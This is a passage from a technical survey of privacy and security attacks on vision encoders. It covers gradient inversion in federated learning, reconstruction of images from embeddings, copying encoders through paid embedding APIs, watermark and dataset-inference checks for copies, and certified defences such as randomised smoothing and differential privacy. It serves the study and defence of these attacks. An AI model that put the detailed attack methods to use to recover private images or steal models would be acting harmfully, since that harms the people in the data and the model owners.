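Whether a larger dataset helps by itself is less clear. Dorseuil and colleagues worked out the answer for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. With *n* training examples and *p* parameters, the expected difference between a model's error on an example when it is left out of training and when it is included is approximately

$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon^2 h}{n-p}$$

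Here *h* measures how unusual the example's features are, and ε measures how far its value lies from what the true relationship predicts. The risk to any one example shrinks as *n* grows and is highest for unusual examples that the model fits badly. But the formula assumes more examples than parameters, and DINOv3 has about four times as many parameters as training images. Meehan and colleagues found that the déjà vu score stayed almost the same between 100,000 and 500,000 images when they kept the number of passes at 1,000.

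A developer could settle much of this with little effort by setting aside a random sample of images before training and later publishing it with a random sample from the training set. Outsiders could then check both samples for near-duplicates and compare members with non-members from the same source.

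## Rebuilding images from gradients and embeddings

Membership and attribute inference recover a fact about a picture. Gradients and embeddings sometimes let an attacker recover the picture itself.

In federated learning, participants keep their images and send a central server only gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. In a Swedish pilot, two healthcare providers used this method to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sweden's privacy regulator found that the shared updates might expose patient data, and the project went no further. The pilot used tables of records, but the evidence that attackers can reconstruct data from gradients is strongest for images.

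### How a linear layer gives away its input

A linear layer computes $a = Wx + b$ from an input *x*. Raising the bias $b_i$ by a small amount raises the output $a_i$ by the same amount, while raising the weight $W_{ij}$ raises it by $x_j$ times as much. The gradients of the loss ℓ are therefore

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_i}\,x_j = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i}\,x_j$$

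Each row of the weight gradient is the input multiplied by that row's bias gradient. If the input is (3, 1) and the bias gradients are (0.5, −0.2), the rows are (1.5, 0.5) and (−0.6, −0.2). The server receives the weight and bias gradients, so it can divide the first row by 0.5 to recover the input, (3, 1).

With more than one image, the server receives only the average of their gradients. Suppose a second image has the input (1, 5) and the same bias gradient of 0.5 in the first row. The average row is (1, 1.5), and dividing by 0.5 gives (2, 3), the average of the two inputs. When ReLU follows the layer, it zeroes some outputs, so each image affects only some of the rows. An attack called SPEAR uses this pattern to separate the images. *SPEAR++* (2025) extends it to batches ten times larger. Vision transformers usually use GELU, which does not zero outputs in this way.

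### Attention and position embeddings

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *APRIL*, derived a similar leak for attention. Let *z* hold the tokens that enter an attention layer, and let *Q*, *K* and *V* be the weight matrices that produce its queries, keys and values. Applying the chain rule to each matrix and adding the results gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\,z^\top = Q^\top \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial Q} + K^\top \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial K} + V^\top \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial V}$$

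The server has every term on the right side of the equation. To solve for *z*, it also needs $\partial \ell / \partial z$, the gradient for the tokens, which participants don't normally share. But many transformers add a learned position embedding to each token to mark its place in the image. Because the embedding is added to the token, its gradient equals $\partial \ell / \partial z$. The server can then solve for the tokens and convert them back to pixels. Lu and colleagues' reconstructions were almost identical to the originals.

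This exact solution fails on batches. It also requires the attention layer to come directly after the position embedding, whereas a standard ViT has a normalisation step in between and a shortcut around the layer. For standard designs, Lu and colleagues start from random noise and adjust it until it produces the same gradients as the private image. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the reconstructed images averaged 0.99 for CIFAR-10 but only 0.10 for ImageNet.

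When participants withheld the position embedding's gradient, the reconstructions became meaningless, even though this removed only 6,528 of about 7.1 million gradient values. A fixed position embedding avoids the leak in the same way. *A Unified Masked Jigsaw Puzzle Framework for Vision and Language Models* (2026) instead proposes shuffling patches, which gives some protection.

### GradViT

Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *GradViT*, obtained much better reconstructions of full-sized photographs. Their attack minimises

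$$\sum_{l} \big\|\nabla_l(\hat{x}) - g_l\big\|_2 + R(\hat{x})$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed batch, $\nabla_l(\hat{x})$ is the gradient it would produce in layer *l*, and $g_l$ is the gradient the participant sent. The term *R* favours natural-looking images. One part of it compares the batch's statistics inside a separate ResNet-50 with those that network recorded during its own training. Another part penalises sudden colour changes between neighbouring patches, because the gradients alone often leave patches in the wrong places. The search takes 120,000 steps and adds the ResNet comparison halfway through.

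The attack on ViT-B/16 reconstructed eight ImageNet photographs at 224×224 pixels with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 15.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 43 colour levels out of 255. The best earlier attack on a ResNet-50 reached 12.9 decibels, and a higher PSNR means smaller pixel errors. Reconstructions from batches of 30 still showed the main features of the photographs.

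Hatamizadeh and colleagues also reconstructed faces and looked for each one's closest match among 15,000 people. They report 100% correct matches for a batch of four and 75% for a batch of eight. They ran each batch size once, so these percentages mean four of four faces and six of eight.

### Tests under more realistic conditions

Valadi and colleagues attacked five modern ImageNet networks in their standard form. The attack used the correct label and a batch of one image, but no separately trained network or image generator. Only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch reduced its reconstruction almost to noise. ViT-B/16 gave only noise even with one image.

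These results don't refute GradViT, which relies on a second network. That network could supply realistic textures, but it had no information about which of 15,000 people was in the batch, so the identifying details must have come from the gradients. Valadi and colleagues also tested only one image per setting, chosen because it was vulnerable on Swin-T, and ran their searches for about 10,000 steps.

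*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found that inversion is harder when the model is well trained or when a batch contains several images with the same label. *CENSOR* (2025) simulated more than a thousand participants and found that the threat lies mostly in the first few passes over the data. Participants who start from a pretrained encoder may therefore be less exposed than those who train one from scratch.

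Participants may also share less information if they use LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) shows how a server can recover much of the lost information by giving participants a model with trainable position embeddings in every layer. With one CIFAR-10 image per update and an image generator trained on similar pictures, this raised PSNR from 15.8 to 25.9. With four images, PSNR rose from 12.1 to 21.0, but the gains were smaller with 16 or 32. When participants took several training steps on 16 images before sending an update, PSNR reached only 13.1 to 13.6.

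Badiya and colleagues call this server "honest but curious" because it follows the training procedure. Valadi and colleagues use the same term for a server that doesn't alter the model, but adding position embeddings to every layer arguably alters it. Participants can at least inspect the design they receive and ask why it includes these embeddings.

Adding enough noise to the gradients makes it harder to rebuild images from them. In Badiya and colleagues' test, the rebuilt image's similarity to the original fell from 0.79 to 0.31 with a noise level of 0.01, and to 0.03 with 0.1. Limiting the size of the gradients without adding noise left similarity at 0.77. Stronger noise also made the trained model less accurate.

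### Do transformers leak more?

*How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022; published at USENIX Security 2024) compared networks of similar size and accuracy, trained with the same recipe. On CIFAR-10, the three networks below were all 82% to 83% accurate in the membership tests.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Swin-T (transformer) | ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) |
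|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference, accuracy | 63.9% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| Inferring race from a gender classifier, accuracy | 68.5% | 73.1% | 72.0% |
| Gradient inversion, PSNR | 10.6 | 36.2 | 31.9 |

Swin-T leaked more than ResNet-50 under all three attacks, and the larger Swin-S leaked more than ResNet-101. The gap was largest for gradient inversion. In a stricter membership test limited to one false alarm per 1,000 non-members, the attack correctly identified 3.7% of Swin-T's training images and 3.2% of ResNet-50's.

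Attention may add to the leakage from transformers, but having fewer activation functions and a different type of normalisation was enough to produce most of it in a network without attention. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transformers are generally more vulnerable than convolutional networks, and hold attention partly responsible. However, ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention, leaked about as much as Swin-T. They also converted a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt-T in 14 steps and repeated the gradient attack after each step. Removing most of the activation functions raised PSNR from 12.4 to 29.9. Replacing batch normalisation, which rescales values using statistics from the whole batch, with layer normalisation, which treats each image separately, raised it from 30.6 to 36.9.

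Valadi and colleagues' results partly agree. A ResNet-18 with an activation after each shortcut connection resisted their attack, while a version without these activations leaked. However, ConvNeXt-T resisted the attack even on CIFAR-10. Valadi and colleagues had replaced its usual first layer, which cuts the image into patches, and Zhang and colleagues found that such layers increase leakage.

#### Why the first layer matters

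When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker only the gradients of ViT-B's first layers, which embed the patches and their positions, the reconstructed image was a nearly perfect copy, with a PSNR of 67.4. PSNR was 39.6 with only the attention gradients and 37.0 with only the gradients of the ordinary linear layers between the attention layers.

The linear-layer argument explains why the first layers leak so much. For one image, the gradient of the patch-embedding weights is

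$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \sum_p g_p\, x_p^\top$$

where $x_p$ holds the pixels of patch *p* and $g_p$ is the gradient for its token. With learned position embeddings, the server receives every $g_p$ directly. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 589,824 linear equations for 150,528 unknown pixel values. Unless the $g_p$ vectors overlap too much, the equations determine the image, whatever the later layers do.

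Valadi and colleagues interpret failures like ViT-B/16's as a sign that the gradients hold too little usable information. For a single image and a standard ViT, the equations suggest that the search method or numerical precision is a more likely cause. With several images, each position gradient is an average over the batch, so this solution no longer works.

### Turning embeddings back into pictures

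An attacker who steals embeddings can train a decoder to reverse them. If the encoder *f* is public, the attacker runs other photographs through it and trains a decoder *G* to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[d\big(x,\, G(f(x))\big)\big]$$

where *d* measures the difference between the original and the reconstruction. The attacker then feeds the stolen embeddings to the decoder. DEFUSE uses the same kind of decoder to look for backdoors.

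*TrustCLIP* (Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) used the image generator Stable Diffusion as the decoder, with a small added network that lets CLIP's features guide it. The reconstructions preserved the layout of a scene and people's poses, apparent age, skin tone and expression, but they were not exact copies. PSNR was 13.6 on a set of scene photographs, equivalent to an error of about 53 colour levels. The paper describes some of the faces as recognisable but doesn't measure how often a reconstruction identified the right person.

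Their attacker had the encoder's whole sequence of tokens. For a 224×224-pixel image, CLIP's ViT-L/14 produces 257 tokens of 1,024 numbers each, or about 263,000 numbers, which is more than the image's 150,528 colour values. A search database often keeps a single vector of 768 numbers per image, which can't preserve nearly as much detail.

A single embedding vector can reveal what a picture shows. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recovers tags and written descriptions from compressed image embeddings without reconstructing the images. These details may be enough to expose a medical condition or the inside of someone's home.

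There is less evidence on DINO. Athanasiou and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that images are easier to rebuild from CLIP's features than from those of self-supervised encoders, but they tested only CLIP. *DRAG* (2025) rebuilds images from vision transformers' tokens using a general image generator, so the attacker doesn't need one trained on the same kind of picture. DINOv3's patch tokens could be a good target because they preserve precise information about each part of an image, though the model's class token alone would reveal less.

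#### Faces and written text

Face recognition encoders are harder to protect because their embeddings have to preserve identity. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) cites attacks in which more than 90% of faces rebuilt from stolen embeddings passed the system's login check. A rebuilt face passes if its embedding is close enough to the stored one, even if the likeness isn't perfect. For general encoders, *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) proposes removing the directions in the embedding space that encode identity.

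Written text is difficult to recover from image embeddings because a small visual error can change a letter, and image generators often draw text badly. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) studies systems that store many vectors for each scanned page, which give an attacker more information than a single vector does. Text is easier to recover from text embeddings, and earlier attacks on these recovered 50% to 70% of the words in a sentence.

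### Keeping embeddings in place of photographs

A company that deletes its photographs but keeps their embeddings has not made the data anonymous. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) gives the same warning about organisations that store text embeddings to comply with data-minimisation policies. If the encoder is public, an attacker who already has a photograph may not need a decoder, because they can embed the photograph and check whether the database contains a close match.

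Adding noise to stored embeddings gives little protection unless there is enough noise to make them nearly useless. Athanasiou and colleagues instead trained a small network to alter CLIP's features so that a decoder can't rebuild the images but a classifier still works. The table shows scene-classification accuracy and how different the reconstructions looked from the originals. A higher difference score means better privacy.

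| Protection | Accuracy | Difference from original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 0.34 |
| Noise, level 0.1 | 82.7% | 0.33 |
| Noise, level 1.0 | 17.4% | 0.68 |
| TrustCLIP | 85.1% | 0.88 |

The decoder in this test had been trained on unprotected features. TrustCLIP still scored 0.80 against a decoder retrained on the protected features. It helped much less in a chatbot that answers questions about pictures, where the difference rose only from 0.32 to 0.39. The chatbot also became worse at counting objects and reading text.

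Database owners can reduce the risk by storing one vector per image instead of all its tokens and applying the same access limits and deletion dates to embeddings as to photographs. Replacing the encoder after a theft doesn't protect the embeddings already stolen, because the attacker can keep using the old encoder.

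## Copying an encoder through its outputs

Embeddings reveal information about the encoder that made them as well as about the picture. Some companies keep an encoder's weights secret and charge customers a fraction of a cent for each embedding. An attacker who buys enough embeddings can train a second network to reproduce them, creating a working copy of the encoder without access to its weights or training images.

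### Why embeddings give away more than labels

A ten-class classifier returns one of ten labels, which carries at most 3.3 bits of information per image. A ResNet-50 encoder returns 2,048 numbers, which locate the image relative to other images the encoder can distinguish. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) copied a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, once from its embeddings and once from the labels of a classifier built on it, then compared the copies on three tasks.

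| Task | Original | Copied from embeddings | Copied from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.0% | 75.5% | 66.9% |
| STL10 (similar photographs) | 67.9% | 64.6% | 56.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 65.1% | 69.6% | 38.1% |

The gap is widest on house numbers, probably because learning CIFAR-10's labels, which cover only animals and vehicles, does little to help a network read digits. The CIFAR-10 row may overstate the performance of the copy made from embeddings, because the attacker's 9,000 queries came from that dataset's test set.

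Copying from embeddings instead of labels helps most when the attacker has no images like the original encoder's training data. In *Can't Steal?* (2022), Sha, He and colleagues measured agreement, the share of images that classifiers built on the copy and on the original label the same way. With CIFAR-10 images as queries, agreement was 71.2% for a copy made from labels and 78.5% for one made from embeddings. With images of house numbers as queries, agreement was 19.2% for labels and 50.7% for embeddings.

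### Training the copy

The simplest method treats each purchased embedding as the correct answer and trains the copy to minimise its distance from that answer. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, add a second term. With $f_t$ as the target encoder, $f_s$ as the copy and *D* as the attacker's images, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[d\big(f_t(x),\, f_s(x)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(f_t(x),\, f_s(A(x))\big)\Big]$$

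where *d* is the distance between two embeddings and $A(x)$ is a randomly flipped or recoloured version of the image. The second term trains the copy to give an altered image the embedding that the target gave the unaltered one. SSL makes the target largely insensitive to such changes, so the attacker can buy one embedding per image and reuse it with any number of altered versions.

In one test, the attacker had 2,500 images and the downstream task was reading traffic signs, on which the original encoder scored 80.7%.

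| How the attacker obtained an encoder | Queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained one on the 2,500 images alone | 0 | 71.4% |
| Matched embeddings, no altered images | 2,500 | 51.5% |
| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 79.2% |
| Bought a new embedding for every altered image | 252,500 | 79.1% |

Plain matching produced a worse encoder than the attacker could have trained without the service. StolenEncoder scored about eight points higher than that baseline.

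### How good and how cheap the copies are

Liu and colleagues also copied a commercial encoder from Clarifai, which charged $3.20 per 1,000 images. Their 5,000 queries cost $16. The copy scored 97.0% on handwritten digits and 58.2% on traffic signs, compared with 97.4% and 61.0% for the original. They contrast the $16 with the $931.60 they paid Clarifai for about 291,000 embeddings to build and test four classifiers. The $931.60 was a usage fee, and the cost of training Clarifai's encoder is not public.

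Copying CLIP took 113,000 images and 54 hours on one graphics processor. OpenAI's original training took about 256,000 processor-hours on a different model of processor. Classifiers built on the copy were at least 93% as accurate as those built on the original at recognizing digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs.

These tasks are too easy to show how much of CLIP or Clarifai's encoder the attacker copied. Clarifai's own score on traffic signs was below the 71.4% in the table above, which came from an encoder trained on 2,500 images, although the two tests used different image sizes. In Dziedzic and colleagues' results on a ResNet-50 encoder trained on ImageNet, the copy falls further behind as the task gets harder.

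| Encoder | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.9% | 90.3% | 71.5% |
| Copy, 50,000 queries | 88.5% | 65.2% | 35.1% |
| Copy, 100,000 queries | 89.0% | 68.1% | 38.9% |
| Copy, 250,000 queries | 90.2% | 80.0% | 57.0% |

The largest copy used about a fifth as many images as the original was trained on and would have cost $800 at Clarifai's price. It nearly matched the original on clothing but was more than 14 points behind on CIFAR-100.

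### What a contrastive loss adds

Simple matching handles each image separately. A copy can achieve a fairly low error by placing every embedding near the average, but it then loses the differences between images that a classifier needs. Sha and colleagues' attack, Cont-Steal, compares images within a batch. Let $x_i'$ and $x_i''$ be two views of image *i*. The loss for that image is

$$\ell(i) = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f_s(x_i'), f_t(x_i''))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f_s(x_i'), f_t(x_k''))/\tau\big) + \sum_{k \neq i}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f_s(x_i'), f_s(x_k'))/\tau\big)}$$

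The numerator and the first sum work as in InfoNCE, with the target's embeddings as the candidates to match. The second sum penalises similarity between the copy's embedding of an image and its embeddings of other images. In a batch of 128, each image has one correct match and 254 wrong ones.

When the attacker queried a CIFAR-10 encoder with STL10 images, the copy's accuracy was 50.0% with simple matching, 76.7% with StolenEncoder, 79.7% with the ordinary InfoNCE loss and 82.8% with Cont-Steal. Most of Cont-Steal's improvement over simple matching therefore doesn't depend on its particular formula.

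Sha and colleagues credit the second sum with raising agreement from 31.4% to 81.7% in another test. But their results table lists the missing part as the comparison with the target's embeddings, which is the first sum. The table seems more likely to be right, since InfoNCE reached 80.6% agreement without Cont-Steal's full set of comparisons.

In their cost estimate, training one SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-10 took 20.01 hours at $2.934 an hour, or about $58.70. Training the copy took 0.62 hours, or $1.82, and 10,000 queries at $1 per 1,000 added $10. The total of about $11.80 is a fifth of the original cost. But the published algorithm sends the target a new view of every image on each pass through the data, so 100 passes would require a million queries and cost $1,000. Copying this encoder is cheap only if the attacker reuses embeddings, as StolenEncoder does.

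### Altering the embeddings

A provider can make its embeddings less informative, but this also affects honest customers, who receive the same embeddings. Liu and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on traffic signs. One of them, poisoning, adds to each embedding the change that most disrupts the training of a copy.

| Change to the embeddings | Honest customer's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
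|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Round to one decimal place | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Keep only the 50 largest of 512 values | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| Poisoning, strongest setting | 56.9% | 40.3% |

Rounding hurt the customer more than the attacker, presumably because rounding errors average out when the copy trains on many images, and the finished copy produces unrounded embeddings. Random noise had a similar effect in Sha and colleagues' tests. At the highest noise level, the customer's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 9.8%, and the copy's from 72.9% to 41.0%. Poisoning hurt the copy more than the customer, but the test assumed that the provider knew exactly how the attacker would train the copy.

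An attacker can also try to undo the changes a defence makes to the embeddings. In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) apply known defences to their own encoders, train a classifier to recognise which defence a provider uses, and train a generator to restore the original embeddings. The classifier was more than 99% accurate, and the restored embeddings raised the copied encoder's accuracy by up to 24.63%.

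### Penalising broad use

A customer who sorts photographs of clothing needs only a small region of the embedding space, whereas an attacker copying the whole encoder needs most of it. Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, turn this difference into a defence. They divide the space into 4,096 buckets so that similar embeddings usually share one, and track the fraction *E* that each customer has filled. The provider then adds random noise with standard deviation

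$$\sigma = \lambda\left[\exp\left(\frac{E}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right) - 1\right]$$

With the paper's settings (λ = 10⁻⁶, α = 1 and β = 0.8), σ is about 0.0002 when a customer has filled 30% of the buckets, 0.03 at 60%, and 1 at 80%. A σ of about 0.5 is enough to reduce classifiers' accuracy to chance. Queries from the ordinary tasks had filled less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries. ImageNet photographs filled about 80% after 100,000 queries.

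On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered an honest customer's accuracy only from 90.4% to 90.2%. When the attacker used 100,000 ImageNet queries, the defence cut the copy's accuracy from 68.1% to 12.0%. When the attacker instead used images from LAION, a web collection, the copy still reached 41.0%.

An attacker could keep each account's coverage low by splitting the queries between accounts, so B4B also transforms each customer's embeddings differently, for example by scaling and mixing the values. Classifiers work equally well on the transformed embeddings, but an attacker has to send the same images from several accounts to learn how to convert one account's embeddings into another's. With 100,000 queries split evenly between two accounts, the copy reached 39.6%. With the same total split among six accounts, it reached 26.6%.

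The tests of B4B with legitimate use covered four narrow datasets. A stock-photo agency indexing its whole collection would fill buckets much as an attacker would, so B4B would make the embeddings it receives useless. The provider could exempt known customers, but would then have to trust them.

### Proving theft afterwards

#### Watermarks

A watermark is hidden behaviour that the owner builds into an encoder and later looks for in a suspect model. Many watermarks are backdoors used for this purpose. Watermarks often disappear when someone copies the encoder through its outputs, just as distillation on clean images weakens a backdoor. When Sha and colleagues used BadEncoder as a watermark, its trigger worked on 99.8% of images in the original encoder but only 13.0% in the copy, compared with 9.5% in a clean encoder.

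Dziedzic and colleagues instead put the mark into every embedding by also training the encoder to recognise whether an image has been rotated by more or less than 180 degrees. Copies inherited this ability. With 50,000 queries, a statistical test gave a probability of about 10⁻²¹ that a copy's success was due to chance. But the owner has to retrain the encoder to add the mark, and an independently developed encoder trained to predict rotation, as RotNet was, might be mistaken for a copy.

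Most newer watermarks aim to identify stolen weights, even after the thief has fine-tuned them. *ArmSSL* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that two earlier watermarks, SSLGuard and SSL-WM, are easy for a thief to detect because marked images cluster tightly. The backdoor scanner DECREE flagged all 64 encoders carrying each watermark and only one of 64 clean encoders.

ArmSSL spreads marked images among ordinary ones, and DECREE detected only eight of 64 cases. The owner checks a suspect model by submitting pairs of images with and without the mark and comparing the confidence scores. This test identified all 64 models derived from the marked encoder and flagged none of 64 independent ones. The main tests used copied weights, so they don't show whether the mark survives in a copy trained from embeddings.

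#### Dataset inference

An owner who never added a watermark can use the training images as evidence of copying. An encoder embeds its training images slightly differently from new ones, and a copy inherits some of this difference. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (Dziedzic, Duan et al., 2022) uses this difference, which membership inference also exploits, to identify copies.

An arbitrator splits the owner's private images into two parts, runs both through the suspect encoder *f*, and fits a probability model *p* to the embeddings of one part. The test then compares the other part, $D_1$, with unseen images *N* from the same source:

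$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{x \in D_1}\log p\big(f(x)\big) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N}\log p\big(f(x)\big)$$

If Δ is clearly above zero, the test classifies the encoder as derived from the private images. A p-value (the probability of so large a difference by chance) below 0.05 counts as theft. Copies of an ImageNet encoder had p-values between 0.00003 and 0.0003, while two independent encoders had p-values of 0.08 and 0.54.

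The test was erratic on smaller thefts. When the attacker used CIFAR-10 images as queries, it identified the copy at 10,000 queries, missed it at 30,000 and 40,000, and identified it again at 50,000. Sha and colleagues report that fine-tuning a copy defeats dataset inference, but the figures they give measure only how similar its embeddings are to the original's. Those figures don't include results from the likelihood test, which had still worked when a thief shuffled the embedding values and similarity fell to almost zero.

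False accusations are a more serious problem. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that dataset inference often falsely flags encoders trained independently on similar data. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) tested a related method, which adds CTRL's trigger to a public dataset and checks whether triggered images cluster in a suspect encoder. This method also falsely flagged encoders, with p-values from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁴⁹. Dai and colleagues' proposal to use such clustering as a watermark may have the same problem.

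An owner can therefore show that a suspect encoder behaves unlike a chosen set of independent encoders, but even a tiny p-value doesn't rule out an innocent cause that the set doesn't cover. Dataset inference can only link a model to the owner's training images. If two companies crawled the same public photographs, it can't show that one copied the other's encoder. Query records from the suspected copier's account would help show how the copying happened.

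### When strong encoders are free

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that stealing CLIP has no practical use, because anyone can download it. The same now applies to DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Secrecy still matters to companies whose encoders learned from images others can't easily collect, such as medical scans or photographs of factory defects. Free encoders could make these private encoders easier to copy, because an attacker can start from DINOv3's weights instead of random ones. B4B would also protect them poorly. If every customer of a chest X-ray service sends chest X-rays, an attacker's queries would cover much the same region of the embedding space as everyone else's.

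Owners who release weights may still want to enforce a licence. *RandMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) proposes a watermark for this purpose, embedded in the encoder's internal representation of a set of reserved images. The paper reports low rates of false alarms and missed copies.

A copy can also help an attacker prepare adversarial images for a service whose encoder is secret. In Sha and colleagues' test, PGD images made on a copy reduced the target's accuracy to 20.3%. Images made on an unrelated network trained on house numbers reduced it to 24.6%, so using the copy lowered accuracy by only about four more points. Ren and colleagues list membership inference and backdoor attacks as other uses for a copy.

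If a service keeps its model secret but runs on a public encoder, an attacker only has to identify the encoder. Closed chatbots that accept images return text instead of embeddings, so the copying methods above don't work on them, but their answers can still reveal details of the encoder. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes how to infer such a model's patch size and how it resizes and crops images before processing them. Knowing these settings made adversarial images prepared on other models more effective.

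## Protections that come with a guarantee

Researchers tested most of the defences described so far against particular attacks, and several failed against attacks designed to get around them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, but it usually lowers accuracy. In *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022; published in 2024), Liu, Qu and colleagues studied guarantees against adversarial examples, poisoned training data and leaks of training data. They found that a good encoder greatly reduces the loss of accuracy.

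### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing counters an attacker's changes to an image by adding much larger random ones. The system makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, classifies the copies and returns the most common label. If that label wins a share *p* of the noisy copies, no change to the image shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

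can alter the answer. Length here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius *R* is about 0.64.

The proof uses the fact that when an attacker shifts the image, the new cloud of noisy copies overlaps the old one. This overlap limits how much of its share the winning label can lose. At worst, a change of length *r* lowers the share from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ). In the example, a change of 0.32 leaves at least 74%, and a change of 0.64 could leave only 50%, at which point another label could win.

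This radius is small compared with the changes made by the attacks in earlier sections. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over a 224×224 image, alters each colour value by about 0.4 levels out of 255. Changing every value by 4 levels gives a length of about 6.1, which is far outside the radius, and a visible patch usually is too. The system must also estimate *p* by sampling. Liu and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image, which means 10,000 passes through the network.

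### Counting the votes that poison can change

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into separate parts, train one classifier on each part and let the classifiers vote. The rule that assigns an image to a part depends only on that image, for example on the sum of its pixel values. An inserted image therefore lands in one part and can change only one vote. If the winning label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the answer is safe against

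$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

inserted or deleted images, apart from a small correction for ties. The division by two is there because a changed vote can leave the winner and go to the runner-up. Suppose that 151 of 250 classifiers vote for "stop sign" and 90 for "speed limit". After 30 changed votes the count is 121 to 120 and the answer stands, but one more change could reverse it. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

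Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against more than 500 insertions into the training data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they certified at least half against nine insertions. Splitting the training data reduces performance more on harder tasks, because each classifier is trained on only a small part of the data.

The guarantees are stronger if the attacker can change labels but not images. Every classifier can then learn from all the images without their labels, and the CIFAR-10 certificate rises to over 300 changed labels. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels an attacker must change to change each classifier's prediction, instead of assuming that one is enough. With only 10 parts,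 they certified up to 26.5% more label changes for the median test image than the older method did with 1,000. Both methods allow self-supervised training on the full image set only because they assume the images are trustworthy, and that assumption fails when an attacker poisons the images used for self-supervised training.

### Differential privacy

A training procedure *A* is differentially private if adding or removing any one example barely changes the range of models it is likely to produce. Formally, for any two training sets *D* and *D′* that differ by one example, and any set of outcomes *S*,

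$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The parameter ε limits how much more likely any result can become because one particular example was in the data. The limit is a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.7 when ε is 1 and 2,981 when ε is 8. The small number δ allows for rare failures.

Differential privacy directly limits membership inference. If an attack wrongly flags one non-member in 1,000, it can catch at most about 0.27% of members when ε is 1. When ε is 8, the limit rises to more than 99.9%, so the guarantee meaningfully limits only attacks that raise false alarms far less often than that.

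The standard training method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each image in a batch of *B*, shortens any gradient longer than *C*, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i} \mathrm{clip}_C(g_i) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and η for the step size. Shortening each image's gradient limits that image's influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, while the limit on each image's gradient stays the same, so large networks trained on little data perform poorly.

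### What a good encoder adds

Liu and colleagues applied these guarantees to classifiers built with and without CLIP. The table gives their results on STL10, which has 5,000 labelled training photographs in ten categories. For the results without CLIP, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, except for nearest neighbours, which used hand-designed image features.

| Protection | Accuracy without CLIP | Accuracy with CLIP | Guarantee without CLIP | Guarantee with CLIP |
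|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 98.5% | – | – |
| Randomised smoothing | 61.0% | 61.2% | radius 0.63 | radius 1.48 |
| Bagging | 55.9% | 97.9% | 5 poisoned images | 70 poisoned images |
| Nearest neighbours | 23.0% | 96.3% | 14 poisoned images | 139 poisoned images |
| Differential privacy | 14.2% | 95.6% | ε = 1 | ε = 1 |

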